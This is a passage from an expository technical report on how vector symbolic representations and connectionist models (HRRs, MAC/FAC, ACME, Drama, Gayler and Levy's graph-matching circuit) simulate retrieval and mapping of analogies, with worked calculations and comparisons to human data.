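The gap is partly due to size, because the new method's memory has 200 × 200 = 40,000 numbers. The noise calculation for multiply-add-permute predicts 99.8 percent accuracy for 1,000 pairs in 40,000 elements, so the new method holds about as much as an ordinary vector of that length. Pence and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary schemes do slightly better when the memory is the same size. The new method saves storage in the vocabulary, where each filler takes 400 numbers instead of 40,000. With 1,000 fillers, the vocabulary and memory together take 440,000 numbers, against 4.1 million for the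 ordinary schemes with 4,096 elements. With 10,000 bindings and p = 3, the best ordinary scheme needed 1,178 times as much total storage to reach a similar accuracy.

These savings limit the algebra. Removing part of a vector destroys information, so unbinding is impossible, and the system can find what is stored only by testing every item in the vocabulary. Pence and colleagues reply that a clean-up memory searches the vocabulary anyway, which is true when retrieving a single filler. But the substitutions that Kanerva and Gayler proposed as a basis for analogy cancel one vector against another without any search, and this method has no equivalent. The treatment of depth has a similar drawback. Because the scrambling function gives unrelated directions for different labels, "biter in the cause" and "biter in the effect" are no more similar than any other two roles. A system would have to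 use the text labels to detect that Spot is the biter in both places.

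## Simulations of finding an analogous episode in memory

Even if one vector can hold the Spot episode, a model of analogy still has to find a useful episode among all those in memory. Aligning the new episode with every stored one would take far too long. Plate instead encoded each episode as a holographic reduced representation (HRR) and ranked the stored episodes by their dot product with the new one. As Gentner and Markman had noted, this can work if episodes with similar structures have similar vectors.

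### What people recall

People are poor at recalling analogies. *MAC/FAC* (Forbus, Gentner and Law, 1994) describes experiments by Gick and Holyoak in which people heard a story and then tried to solve an analogous problem. About 30 percent solved it. When the experimenters told people to think about the story, 80 to 90 percent succeeded, so most had remembered the story without seeing that it was relevant.

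A second set of experiments varied the kind of similarity between stories. Participants read 32 stories, including one about a hawk called Karla who gives her feathers to a hunter. About a week later they read 20 new stories and wrote down any earlier story that came to mind. Each new story shared its main events with one of the old ones, but the pairs differed in what else they had in common.

| Kind of match | Similar objects? | Same causal structure? | Old story recalled |
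|---|---|---|---|
| Literal similarity | yes | yes | 56 percent |
| Surface similarity | yes | no | 53 percent |
| Analogy | no | yes | 12 percent |
| Events only | no | no | 9 percent |

Participants also rated how well conclusions from one story would carry over to the other. They rated analogies well above surface matches, and judged the surface matches they had recalled most easily to be unsound. Causal structure had only a weak effect on recall, with a small, statistically significant gain in one of three studies and no significant gain in the other two. Other researchers found larger effects among experts and people who had studied the material intensively.

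### Counting features

MAC/FAC, short for "many are called but few are chosen", explains this pattern with two stages. The first, MAC, reduces each episode to a vector that counts how often each relation and attribute occurs in it, ignoring who did what to whom. It scales these vectors to the same length, takes the dot product of each with the new episode's vector, and keeps the best match and any others within 10 percent of it. The second stage, FAC, runs the Structure Mapping Engine on the episodes MAC kept, and again keeps the best match and any that score almost as well.

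The first stage exists because alignment is slow. On the workstation that Forbus and colleagues used, comparing two lists took about 0.002 seconds and aligning two episodes took about four seconds. At those speeds, searching a million episodes would take about half an hour by comparing lists and 46 days by aligning episodes.

The list for the Spot episode contains one cause, one bite, one flight, one dog and one person. Like a plain sum of vectors, this list is the same for both episodes about Fido and John, so both score 1. The cross-mapping in which Fred bites the dog Rover also scores 1. Both episodes about Felix and Mort share three of the five features and score 0.6. If all five episodes were in memory, MAC would discard the true analogy before it reached the alignment program.

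That is roughly what happens to people, and Forbus and colleagues count it in the model's favour. They translated 45 of the experimental stories into logical notation and tested the model on them. In one test, the model's memory held four variants of each of nine stories. Given the original stories, it recalled the literally similar variant for 78 percent, the surface match for 44 percent, the analogy for 22 percent and the events-only match for none. The order agrees with the human data, but the percentages don't. In an easier test, with 18 stories in memory, the model recalled the right story for 67 percent of analogies. Forbus and colleagues had decided to judge the model only by the order, since the percentages depend on details of the stories.

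They also tested which parts of the design produced the result. When the lists contained only attributes, such as "dog", no setting of the two cutoffs reproduced the human order. With only relations in the lists, the model reproduced that order only when MAC passed on about half of the memory, which is too much for a useful filter.

The main alternative at the time was ARCS, by Thagard, Holyoak and colleagues. It is a localist network that applies several constraints at once and matches related words as well as identical ones. Forbus and colleagues ran both programs on the ARCS test material, 100 of Aesop's fables and 25 Shakespeare plays. Given a story analogous to the fable of the sour grapes, MAC/FAC retrieved the fable, while ARCS ranked *The Taming of the Shrew* first and the fable fourteenth. MAC/FAC was also typically about a hundred times faster. However, it retrieved the Karla story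 when given the version that shared only its events, which people rarely do. Forbus and colleagues attributed this to the ARCS encodings, which included almost no surface detail.

By 2017, Forbus and colleagues had argued that feature vectors and other distributed representations are insufficient to explain much of human thought, but their own model of memory still began by comparing vectors. They therefore disagree with Plate less about whether vectors can be used to search a memory than about how much structure vectors can carry.

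### Plate's experiment

Plate compared the Spot episode with five others: the four in the table at the start of this report and the cross-mapping with Fred and Rover. He gave each kind of creature a random vector and made each individual the sum of its kind and a random vector of its own. Spot and Fido, who are both dogs, therefore have a similarity of about 0.5, and Spot and Felix have a similarity of about 0. He then built the Spot episode in three steps, rescaling every sum to length 1:

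bite event = bite + biter ⊛ Spot + bitten ⊛ Jane

flight = flee + fleer ⊛ Jane + pursuer ⊛ Spot

episode = cause + (Jane + Spot) + bite event + flight + cause₁ ⊛ bite event + cause₂ ⊛ flight

The bite and the flight each appear twice, once bound to a causal role and once unbound. The unbound copies and the plain vectors for Jane and Spot make the episode resemble any other that involves a bite, a flight, Jane or Spot.

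Plate used vectors of 2,048 elements and repeated the experiment 100 times with new random vectors. We can predict his average scores by hand. The six parts of the episode are nearly unrelated and have equal weight, so the dot product of two episodes is close to the average similarity of their corresponding parts. For example, when Fido bites John, the bite matches completely and the biter and the victim each match by half, so the average is (1 + ½ + ½)/3 = ⅔.

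| Part of the episode | Fido bit John (literal similarity) | Fred bit Rover (cross-mapping) | Felix bit Mort (analogy) | John fled, so Fido bit (surface similarity) | Mort bit Felix (false analogy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cause | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| participants | ½ | ½ | 0 | ½ | 0 |
| bite event | ⅔ | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅔ | ⅓ |
| flight | ⅔ | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅔ | ⅓ |
| event in the role of cause | ⅔ | ⅓ | ⅓ | 0 | ⅓ |
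| event in the role of effect | ⅔ | ⅓ | ⅓ | 0 | ⅓ |
| Predicted score | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Plate's average score | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.39 |

In 94 of the 100 runs, literal similarity came first, the cross-mapping and the surface match next, and the two episodes about Felix and Mort last. The exceptions came from random variation between runs, and there was only one when the vectors had 4,096 elements.

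The plain HRR improves on MAC by separating literal similarity from surface similarity, but it gives the true and the false analogy the same score. In the Spot episode the biter is also the pursuer, and the sum doesn't encode this directly. The vector biter ⊛ Spot is equally dissimilar to biter ⊛ Felix and biter ⊛ Mort, so the score doesn't depend on which of the two bites.

The similarity score also reflects causal order, even when the animals are of different kinds. Kleyko and colleagues give the example "Mort fled from Felix, causing Felix to bite Mort", which shares only its events with the Spot episode. Plate's formula would give it a score of about 0.28, because the cause is now the flight instead of the bite. Plain HRRs therefore capture which event caused which, but not which participant plays several parts.

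### Putting the other roles into the filler

Plate's remedy, which he calls contextualization, is to mix into each filler a description of the other roles it plays. In the bite event, Spot becomes a blend of Spot and a typical pursuer:

biter ⊛ (0.71 × Spot + 0.71 × typical pursuer)

Unbinding the pursuer role from the plain vector for "flee" gives the vector for a typical pursuer. In the same event, Jane's vector becomes a blend of the vectors for Jane and a typical fleer. Plate first added context only to the episodes in memory, and then to the Spot episode as well.

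| Episode | No context | Context in memory only | Context in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fido bit John (literal similarity) | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Fred bit Rover (cross-mapping) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Felix bit Mort (analogy) | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| John fled, so Fido bit (surface similarity) | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Mort bit Felix (false analogy) | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

When both episodes include context, the similarity between Spot and Felix in the biter role rises from 0 to 0.5, because both also pursue and so half of each blend is the same. In the false analogy, Mort is a biter who flees, so his context has nothing in common with Spot's and the score stays at 0.39. Both analogies ranked above the surface match and the false analogy in all 100 runs.

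In the middle column, the stored episodes have context but the Spot episode does not, and the ranking hardly changes from that of plain HRRs. A system could therefore store each episode once and decide at search time how much weight to give structure. Plate points out that re-encoding a whole memory for each comparison would be impractical.

This flexibility also lets the model fit human data on both recall and soundness judgements. Without context, the similarity scores are highest for literal similarity (0.70), followed by surface similarity (0.47), analogy (0.39) and events only (0.28), which matches the order in which people recall stories. With context on both sides, analogy scores higher than surface similarity, as it does when people judge soundness. But Plate's model does not explain why people would search without context and judge with it, so the modeller has to choose the setting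 that produces each fit.

The sizes of the differences in plain HRR similarity also do not match those in human recall. People recalled literal and surface matches about equally often, and both far more often than analogies, whereas plain HRRs put a large gap between literal and surface similarity and a small one between surface similarity and analogy. Plate's paper gives no rule for converting dot products into recall probabilities, so his results support only a claim about order among a handful of short episodes. Plate describes the method as a possible first stage for a model of reminding and does not intend it as a model of complex or creative analogy.

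### Two boys and two dogs

Contextualization works only when no two participants fill the same set of roles. Plate's counterexample has two boys and two dogs. Suppose that Rex bites Al and Gus bites Ben. In one version, each boy flees from the dog that bit him. In the other, Al flees from Gus and Ben flees from Rex. The role-filler pairs for the flights are:

| Version | Al's flight | Ben's flight |
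|---|---|---|
| Each flees from his own biter | fleer ⊛ Al + pursuer ⊛ Rex | fleer ⊛ Ben + pursuer ⊛ Gus |
| Each flees from the other dog | fleer ⊛ Al + pursuer ⊛ Gus | fleer ⊛ Ben + pursuer ⊛ Rex |

Added together, the two rows contain the same four terms. Binding the flights to the role of effect multiplies every term by the same vector, so the totals remain equal. Context does not help, because it describes each participant separately, while the two versions differ in which dog chases which boy. In both versions each boy is bitten and flees, and each dog bites and pursues, so every boy's blend contains a typical fleer and every dog's a typical pursuer.

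A designer could fix this case by treating each boy's bite and flight as a separate episode and working out the context within each one. In Al's episode, Rex would then be a biter and pursuer in the first version but only a biter in the second. However, the designer would have to know in advance where to draw the boundary between episodes.

Plate also doubted that the method would scale. A dot product adds up every local match, including matches that could not belong to the same mapping. Longer episodes can have more conflicting matches, so the sum becomes a worse guide to how well two episodes align. He suggested dividing each episode into chunks and making each chunk a node in a network, with activation spreading between related nodes, but he did not test this.

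MAC has a related weakness. According to *Spontaneous Analogy by Piggybacking on a Perceptual System*, when the relevant part of an episode belongs to a much larger structure, the counts from the rest of that structure outweigh those from the relevant part.

### Sparse codes and larger collections

Plate continued this line of work in several papers, including *Analogy retrieval and processing with distributed vector representations* (2000). Summarising that work, Kleyko and colleagues say that a single comparison of HRRs gives results consistent with both the psychological experiments and the leading two-stage models, so the computationally light filter and the more demanding alignment are no longer both needed. They add that Plate used different episodes from those used to test the leading models, so it is unclear how his encoding would have performed on the fables and plays.

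Dmitri Rachkovskij took up the question with another kind of vector, a long string of 0s with a small proportion of 1s. *Binding and Normalization of Binary Sparse Distributed Representations by Context-Dependent Thinning* (Rachkovskij and Kussul, 2001) describes how to bind such vectors by overlaying them and then deleting some of the 1s. Which of Spot's 1s survive depends on what else is in the overlay, so Spot-as-biter shares some 1s with Spot and some with Spot-as-pursuer. In an HRR, those three vectors would be unrelated.

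*Representation and processing of structures with binary sparse distributed codes* (Rachkovskij, 1999) compares its scheme with HRRs and binary spatter codes, estimating the similarity of episodes by counting the 1s that their vectors share. Kleyko and colleagues report that the results on Plate's episodes were similar to Plate's own.

*Similarity-Based Retrieval with Structure-Sensitive Sparse Binary Distributed Representations* (Rachkovskij and Slipchenko, 2012) tested retrieval on larger collections, the same ones used to test the leading two-stage models. In their survey, Kleyko and colleagues report "some increase in the recall and a noticeable increase in the precision" over those models, and less computation in most cases. Recall is the share of relevant episodes that a system finds, and precision is the share of the episodes it returns that are relevant. Rachkovskij co-wrote the survey,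 so he is partly summarizing his own results.

The study is the best evidence that Plate's approach works beyond a few sentences about animals. It is weaker evidence about human memory, because a search engine should find as many good analogies as possible, whereas a model of human memory should miss most of them. People missed 88 percent of the analogies in the experiment with the Karla stories.

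### What the designers supplied

In all of these simulations, someone decides what happened in each episode before the simulation starts. Plate chose six roles, and Forbus and colleagues wrote statements such as one saying that the hunter attacked Karla. *Spontaneous Analogy by Piggybacking on a Perceptual System* points out that ARCS also requires someone to have already marked where each episode begins and ends.

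A list of roles is not enough for contextualization. To mix a typical pursuer into the representation of Spot as biter, the encoder has to know that the dog that bites is the same dog that Jane flees from, and then look up his other roles in the episode. A program can do this easily when the episode is in logical notation, but this is a symbolic operation on a symbolic description, carried out before the vectors are compared.

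The scores also depend on shared labels, as the answer about the dollar of Mexico did. If Felix had scratched Mort, causing Mort to run away, and these relations and their roles had new random vectors, only the vector for "cause" would match. The score would fall to about 0.17, below that of the false analogy. MAC has the same problem because it counts only identical labels. ARCS avoids it by looking up related words in WordNet, but people compiled that database too.

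Finally, whether analogies outrank surface matches depends on which parts the designer includes and how heavily the designer weights them. If the same proportions apply to both episodes, the analogy about Felix and Mort ranks above the surface match only when the weight on context exceeds 0.5, and Plate set it to 0.71. If we drop the unbound copies of the bite and the flight from his formula, the analogy scores about 0.42 and the surface match about 0.38 without any context. The true and false analogies still tie without context, so contextualization does help separate them.

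## Simulations of mapping one situation onto another

Plate's best encoding gives the Spot episode and the episode about Felix and Mort a similarity of 0.61. That score can help a system decide which episode to recall, but it doesn't pair Spot with Felix or Jane with Mort. Without those pairs, a system that learns that Mort hid after running away can't predict whether Jane or Spot will hide. The calculation for the dollar of Mexico does return a matching item, but only because its designer had assigned the dollar and the peso to the same role. A model of mapping has to find the correspondences without being given them in advance.

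### A unit for every possible match

One of the best-known simulations of mapping is the Analogical Constraint Mapping Engine (ACME), which the psychologist Keith Holyoak and the philosopher Paul Thagard published in 1989. Given two situations in logical notation, it builds a network in which each unit stands for one possible match. For the episodes about Spot and Felix, there are units for Spot = Felix, Spot = Mort, Jane = Felix and Jane = Mort. Other units pair the relations and the whole statements. Units for matches that belong together excite each other, and units for rival matches, such as Spot = Felix and Spot = Mort, inhibit each other.

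Two sets of matches are each consistent. If Spot's bite corresponds to Felix's bite, Spot matches Felix, Jane matches Mort, and the two flights match. If Spot's bite instead corresponds to Mort's flight, Spot matches Mort, Jane matches Felix, and Jane's flight matches Felix's bite. The causal relation favors the first set because the bite comes first in both episodes. The shared relation name "bite" also favors it.

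The network finds the better group by settling. Each unit has an activation a between −1 and 1, and on every cycle all units update at once:

new a = a(1 − decay) + excitation × (1 − a) + inhibition × (a + 1)

Excitation is the sum of the positive signals that reach a unit, and inhibition is the sum of the negative ones. Units with an activation below zero send no signal. If many active units support a match, its activation rises towards 1 and lowers the activations of competing matches, until the activations stop changing.

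Holyoak and Thagard, in *Analog mind*, call the theory behind this the multiconstraint theory. It has three constraints, none of them absolute. Structure favours one-to-one matches with matching arguments, similarity favours pairs with related meanings, and purpose favours whatever matters to the person's goals. Burns and Holyoak, who applied ACME to analogies between letter strings, note that structure has the most influence in the model.

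The theory predicts that people's matches will be consistent with one another. During the Gulf crisis of 1990 and 1991, many people compared Saddam Hussein with Hitler. Someone who then matches George Bush with Churchill should match the United States of 1991 with wartime Britain, while someone who matches him with Roosevelt should match it with the United States of the 1940s. Spellman and Holyoak (1992), in *If Saddam Is Hitler Then Who Is George Bush?*, tested ACME's predictions with a survey and an experiment, and found that people strongly tended to produce coherent mappings. This is evidence for the constraints, but it doesn't favour ACME's network over other programs that enforce them, such as the Structure Mapping Engine.

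### Drama: vectors underneath the network

Drama, short for Distributed Representation Analogy Mapper, keeps ACME's settling procedure but changes how the network gets built. Eliasmith and Thagard (2001), in *Integrating Structure and Meaning*, encoded every statement as an HRR with 512 elements. One of their examples likens the pang of seeing a beautiful woman for the first time to feeling Cupid's arrow in the heart. The statement that the heart feels the arrow becomes

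(relation ⊛ feels) + (agent ⊛ heart) + (object ⊛ arrow)

and the statement that this causes the hurt contains that vector as a filler.

Drama first takes the dot product of every statement in one situation with every statement in the other. If a pair scores above 0.2 and has the same number of parts, Drama creates a unit for the match. In the Cupid example, the two causal statements score highest because both contain "cause". Drama then unbinds both statements, cleans up the results, and adds units for the matches between their parts: the feeling with the seeing, and the hurt with the pang. Unbinding those parts matches arrow with radiant beauty and heart with observer. Units from the same statement excite each other with a strength of 0.1, and conflicting units inhibit each other with a strength of 0.2. If no statements are similar enough, Drama considers any pair with the same number of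 parts.

The vectors therefore act as a filter. ACME includes many improbable matches and rejects them as the network settles, whereas Drama mostly creates units for matches that similarity or structure has already suggested, and its networks were usually smaller.

| Analogy | Units in ACME | Units in Drama | Main matches Drama found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welding a filament inside a bulb, destroying a tumour | 192 | 117 | filament with tumour, bulb with healthy tissue |
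| Flow of water, flow of heat | 127 | 35 | pressure with temperature, water with heat |
| A farmer with a fox, a goose and corn; missionaries and cannibals | 144 | 84 | cannibals with fox or goose, missionaries with goose or corn |
| Children's animal stories, causes stated | 214 | about 188 | depended on the animals |
| Children's animal stories, causes left out | 125 | about 52 | depended on the animals |
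| Three boys and three dogs with unrelated traits | 43 | 43 | the pairing most people choose |

The last row tests structure without help from meaning. Bill is smart and tall, Steve is smart, and Tom is timid and tall. Rover is hungry and friendly, Fido is hungry, and Blackie is frisky and friendly. The only pairing that fits is Bill with Rover, Steve with Fido and Tom with Blackie, and Drama found it.

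The animal stories come from an experiment by Gentner and Toupin, in which children transferred a story about a dog, a seal and a penguin to other animals. Some versions stated why things happened, for example that the dog was angry because it was jealous. The new animals could resemble the old ones in the same roles, be unrelated to them, or resemble them in the wrong roles, as when a seagull took the dog's part and a walrus the penguin's. Drama has a setting for how heavily similarity counts. Eliasmith and Thagard set it low to simulate children aged eight to ten and high for children aged four to six, and counted the mapping errors.

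| Animals in the new story | Older setting, causes stated | Older setting, causes left out | Younger setting, causes stated | Younger setting, causes left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar, same roles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unrelated | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Similar, wrong roles | 0 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The pattern resembles the children's. Older children could map a story with stated causes whatever the animals were, while the causes did little to help younger children when similar animals swapped roles. One setting accounts for the difference between the age groups, which makes it plausible that children rely less on similarity as they grow. The evidence is thin, though, because each figure comes from what the paper calls a typical run, and Eliasmith and Thagard chose the two settings themselves.

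In the heat-flow analogy, Drama correctly paired water with heat and coffee with the beaker. But it also accepted a match between "water has a flat top" and "coffee has a flat top", with an activation of 0.75. That match makes sense only if water corresponds to coffee, so the final mapping breaks the rule that matching statements must have matching arguments. Constraints that only raise or lower a match's activation can leave inconsistent matches like this one, which the Structure Mapping Engine would exclude.

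Drama also failed to explain an asymmetry in human problem solving. Children and adults can use the farmer's problem to help solve the missionaries problem but not the reverse, whereas Drama mapped the two equally well in both directions.

Drama's designers chose the statements, wrote down that a seal is an animal and an ocean-goer, and could mark some statements as important. Marking importance matters in an extended version of the heat-flow problem, where diameter and pressure both take part in causal statements. Eliasmith and Thagard argue that the Structure Mapping Engine could not choose between the two, whereas Drama succeeds because they told it that the cause of the flow was important. They acknowledge that the programmer determines the statements, and say that this is true of all current models of analogy.

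### The rewiring objection

Drama makes its final decision in a localist network with one unit per match, as in ACME. Gayler and Levy criticize this design in *A Distributed Basis for Analogical Mapping* (2009). They accept that neurons could carry out the settling, but find it implausible that a brain could construct the network. The units and connections depend on the two situations, so a brain would have to wire up a new network in a fraction of a second for every comparison. The alternative is to have a unit ready for every match that might come up. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, that would take more than a billion units for pairs of single words alone.

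Drama's vectors don't remove the problem, since the program still takes the statements apart one at a time to build the network. Eliasmith and Thagard considered encoding the whole mapping network in HRRs and sketched how the Cupid network would look, but they did not run it. It would have needed longer vectors, and their analogies already took days on the computers they had. They also hadn't settled how to represent and update the activations.

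Gayler and Levy wanted a circuit with fixed connections, in which only the activity changes from one problem to the next. They treated mapping as graph matching. A graph is a set of points, called vertices, some of which are joined in pairs by edges. If objects are vertices and relations are edges, then mapping one situation onto another means pairing the vertices so that joined pairs go with joined pairs. They built on a method that Marcello Pelillo published in 1999, which uses an equation from evolutionary game theory. Every possible match has a weight, and each round updates it:

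new weight = old weight × support ÷ total

A match's support is the sum of the weights of all matches compatible with it, and the total is the sum of weight × support over all matches. Well-supported matches gain weight while the others lose it, as successful strategies spread in a population.

The test problem matches vertices A, B, C and D in one graph to P, Q, R and S in the other. Each of the 16 possible matches starts with a weight of 1/16, or 0.0625. The match A = P is compatible with nine others and A = Q with only three, so one round of Pelillo's rule raises the weight of A = P to 0.1125 and lowers that of A = Q to 0.0375. C and D have the same role in the first graph, as do R and S in the second, so two answers are equally good. Both include A = P and B = Q. One adds C = R and D = S, and the other adds C = S and D = R.

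### The circuit, step by step

Pelillo's method needs one number for every match and one for every pair of matches. Gayler and Levy replaced all these numbers with vectors in the multiply-add-permute scheme. They represented each vertex as a random string of +1s and −1s.

The first step produces all the candidate matches at once. Multiplying the sums of the two sets of vertices gives

(A + B + C + D) × (P + Q + R + S) = (A × P) + (A × Q) + ... + (D × S)

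This single vector, which I will call the state vector, holds all 16 possible matches with equal weight. It represents the circuit's current estimate of the mapping.

The second step encodes the evidence. It represents each edge as the product of its two vertices and adds up the edges of each graph to get one vector. Multiplying the two graphs' vectors gives a sum of four-way products. If one graph has an edge between A and B and the other has an edge between P and Q, the sum contains A × B × P × Q. Gayler and Levy did the same for pairs of vertices without an edge and added the two results, because Pelillo's method also counts the absence of an edge in both graphs as evidence.

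In the third step, the circuit multiplies the state vector by the evidence vector. The state vector contains A × P, and

(A × P) × (A × B × P × Q) = B × Q

because A and P each appear twice and cancel. The possibility that A matches P has become support for the match between B and Q. All other matches pass on their support in the same multiplication, whatever the number of edges.

The fourth step combines the old weights with the new support, and is the hardest. If the state vector contains A × P with weight 0.2 and the support vector contains it with weight 0.5, the result should contain it with weight 0.1. Ordinary multiplication can't do this, since A × P times itself cancels to a string of ones that no longer identifies the match. The solution is to shuffle the elements of the two vectors in two different fixed ways before multiplying them. Write X for any match, such as A × P. The shuffled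 product contains shuffle₁(X) × shuffle₂(X), which doesn't cancel. The circuit multiplies it by a stored vector that contains, for each candidate match, the term X × shuffle₁(X) × shuffle₂(X):

[shuffle₁(X) × shuffle₂(X)] × [X × shuffle₁(X) × shuffle₂(X)] = X

Each shuffled copy of X cancels with the identical copy in the stored vector, leaving only X, multiplied by both weights. If the two vectors contain different matches, X and Y, their shuffled product has no counterpart in the stored vector and remains noise. Averaging over many copies of the circuit with different shuffles reduces that noise.

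Finally, the circuit cleans up the result, rescales it and feeds it back in as the new state vector.

Levy and Gayler tested the fourth step separately in *"Lateral Inhibition" in a Fully Distributed Connectionist Architecture*. They added three vectors, weighting one 2 percent more than the others, and repeatedly combined the sum with itself, using 2,000 elements and 100 shuffles. The favoured vector soon dominated. Psychologists had regarded this kind of winner-takes-all competition as a strength of localist networks, and the experiment is good evidence that it doesn't require such networks.

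### One small test

Gayler and Levy ran the full circuit on the two four-vertex graphs, using vectors of 10,000 elements and 50 copies of the shuffling step. One consistent set of matches came to dominate in fewer than 100 rounds. Pelillo's version needed a little added random noise to choose between the two equally good answers, but the vector version was already noisy enough to do so. Its final weights were close to the ideal values of 0.25 for each of the four correct matches and zero for the others.

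This answers the objection in principle, because the connections stay the same for every problem and no step takes the situations apart. However, the test used graphs of only four vertices, and the number of terms rises steeply with graph size. Two physics problems of the size that Forbus and colleagues report, with 32 entities and 87 relations each, would produce 1,024 candidate matches, whereas a vector of 10,000 elements can reliably hold about 300. If each relation joined a different pair of entities, the evidence vector would have 7,569 terms from the edges and about 167,000 more from the missing edges. The circuit doesn't have to read back every term, so it might tolerate more noise than these figures suggest. Gayler and Levy named larger graphs as their next step. The localist form of Pelillo's method has handled graphs with more than 65,000 vertices, so any obstacle to larger graphs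 would come from the vectors.

Someone also has to load the clean-up memory, which in the simulation was a table of the candidate matches for the problem. The stored vector in the fourth step held the same matches. The connections don't change, but the memory has an entry for every possible match, much as ACME has a unit for each. Gayler and Levy think this is reasonable if retrieval finishes before mapping starts, though they would have preferred a memory filled with things the system had met before.

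They also consider it psychologically implausible to use missing edges as evidence, and used them only to reproduce Pelillo's results. Someone who compares Spot and Jane with Felix and Mort presumably doesn't list all the pairs of unrelated things.

The graphs also have no labels or directions. Since A × B equals B × A, an edge can record that something happened between Spot and Jane but not who bit whom. Gayler and Levy reply that extra vertices and edges can encode labels, meanings and purposes, and that what to encode is a separate question. But the extra structure adds terms, and the tie in the Spot episode depends on this kind of information.

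### Learning a mapping from examples

ACME, Drama and Gayler and Levy's circuit all solve each problem from scratch. Emruli and Sandin (2013), in *Analogical Mapping with Sparse Distributed Memory*, asked whether a system could instead learn a transformation from examples and apply it to new objects. Their main case is the step from "the circle is above the square" to "the square is below the circle". Writing f for the upper object and g for the lower one, the two statements are

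x = above + (above₁ × f) + (above₂ × g)

y = below + (below₁ × g) + (below₂ × f)

Multiplying x by y gives nine terms. In two of them the same object appears twice and cancels, leaving above₁ × below₂ and above₂ × below₁. A third, above × below, contains no object. These three terms are the same in every example, while the other six depend on the objects. When the products from several examples are added, the three constant terms reinforce each other and the rest behave like noise. Multiplying the sum by a new statement, "the star is above the diamond", gives a noisy version of "the diamond is below the star".

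Kanerva had already described this method. Emruli and Sandin added a way to store many such transformations without sorting them by hand. They used Kanerva's sparse distributed memory, which has a fixed number of storage locations, each with a random address. An incoming statement activates the locations whose addresses are most similar to it, and the memory adds the product x × y to their contents. Two statements about one thing being above another share the vector for "above", so they tend to activate some of the same locations, where their products accumulate. Statements about other relations mostly activate other locations. The memory also preserves the direction of a mapping, whereas a plain product x × y would turn y into x as readily as x into y, which is wrong for a step such as "mother" to "parent".

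With 1,000-element vectors and a single location, the unit chose the right answer for new objects after only three examples in all 5,000 simulated runs, though it had only four candidates to choose from. With 100 locations, a quarter of them active at a time, it was right more than 99.9 percent of the time after 30 examples. When a small fraction of locations is active, the unit recalls its training examples accurately but generalises poorly, because their products rarely overlap, while a large fraction causes unrelated relations to interfere. With ten relations and ten examples of each, errors on new objects were lowest when about a fifth of the locations were active. Errors also fell as the vectors grew to about 10,000 elements and changed little beyond that.

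These results meet Marcus's demand that a system apply a rule to items it has never seen, and the unit needs very few examples. But it learns one fixed rewriting of one relation, and every training example comes with the correct answer. It would not work out that Spot corresponds to Felix without being shown that rewriting. Emruli and Sandin say that researchers don't know whether such techniques succeed because of the hand-made structures they start from. *Analogical mapping and inference with binary spatter codes and sparse distributed memory* (Emruli, Gayler and Sandin, 2013) extended the approach from mapping to inference.

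A more recent proposal drops relations between parts altogether. Goldowsky and Sarathy (2024), in *Analogical Reasoning Within a Conceptual Hyperspace*, combine vector binding with conceptual spaces, a theory by the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors in which a concept is a region in a space of measurable qualities. Their example asks what is to orange as blue is to purple. Each colour has a position on three axes, calculated from its hue, saturation and brightness. To encode a position, they raise a random vector of complex numbers for each axis to the power of the coordinate and bind the three results, so purple is

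x^6.2 ⊛ y^−6.2 ⊛ z^5.3

Binding adds the exponents and unbinding subtracts them, so unbinding purple from orange and then binding blue gives the position orange − purple + blue. Decoding the answer means finding three coordinates in one vector. With 41 possible values on each axis, there are 68,921 combinations, and an iterative search called a resonator network found the nearest one in two steps. Goldowsky and Sarathy identify it as yellow. Their printed figures contain an error, since they give a saturation of 75, but their own formulas give about 21 for the coordinates they report.

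The example is a single analogy in a three-dimensional space, which can be solved by adding and subtracting three pairs of numbers. Goldowsky and Sarathy concede that the vector version is more complicated than ordinary coordinates for a toy problem, but hope it will be worthwhile in larger systems and on brain-like hardware. They do not address how a system would extract the colours from an image, retrieve suitable examples from memory, or find out which qualities the concepts share. The test came fifteen years after Gayler and Levy's circuit but used a simpler kind of analogy, so it does not show whether the circuit scales.

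### Must the structure be explicit?

Forbus and colleagues argue that none of this will be enough. They reason from the evidence for structure mapping that if analogy is central to human thought and works by aligning relations, including relations between relations, then the mind must represent relations. They call such representations symbolic, meaning structured descriptions that include relations and their bindings. They support this with programs built around the Structure Mapping Engine, one of which learned to solve new problems from an advanced school physics exam after one or two worked examples. In another test, a program judged whether simple facts, such as a person's nationality, were likely to be true. It did as well as the best vector-based systems with far fewer examples.

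They then give several reasons why distributed representations fall short. One is the size of the vocabulary. The part of the Cyc knowledge base that they use has more than 118,000 attributes, 23,550 relations with two arguments and 4,786 with three, so a list with a slot for every possible feature would need hundreds of millions or billions of slots. Vector symbolic representations avoid this problem because a new relation only needs a new random vector of the same length. The clean-up memory would have to store about 146,000 of these vectors, which would fit in less than 200 megabytes if each had 10,000 elements of +1 or −1.

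They also objected that the neural networks of the time needed huge amounts of data, and that adding a new term to a set of learned vectors meant retraining from the beginning. Neither objection applies to Emruli and Sandin's unit, which generalised from three examples and can add a new relation at any time. The claim that distributed systems can't handle a large range of relations also now looks doubtful for trained networks, given how well they handle language and computer code.

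The objection about speed is stronger. People understand a one-sentence metaphor within about 1.5 seconds, and Forbus and colleagues doubt that methods that scan nested structure step by step, as Drama does, can be that fast. Eliasmith and Thagard reply that a parallel machine could perform each dot product or decoding in one step, but they didn't have such a machine. Gayler and Levy's circuit avoids the scan but needs up to 100 rounds, and nobody has measured how long those rounds would take in neurons.

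Forbus and colleagues criticise Drama in particular for drawing no inferences, and say that it therefore could not replace the Structure Mapping Engine in any of their larger programs. Eliasmith and Thagard had expected that adding inference would be a minor change, because ACME could already fill a gap if the programmer put an "unknown" item in it, but they did not make the change.

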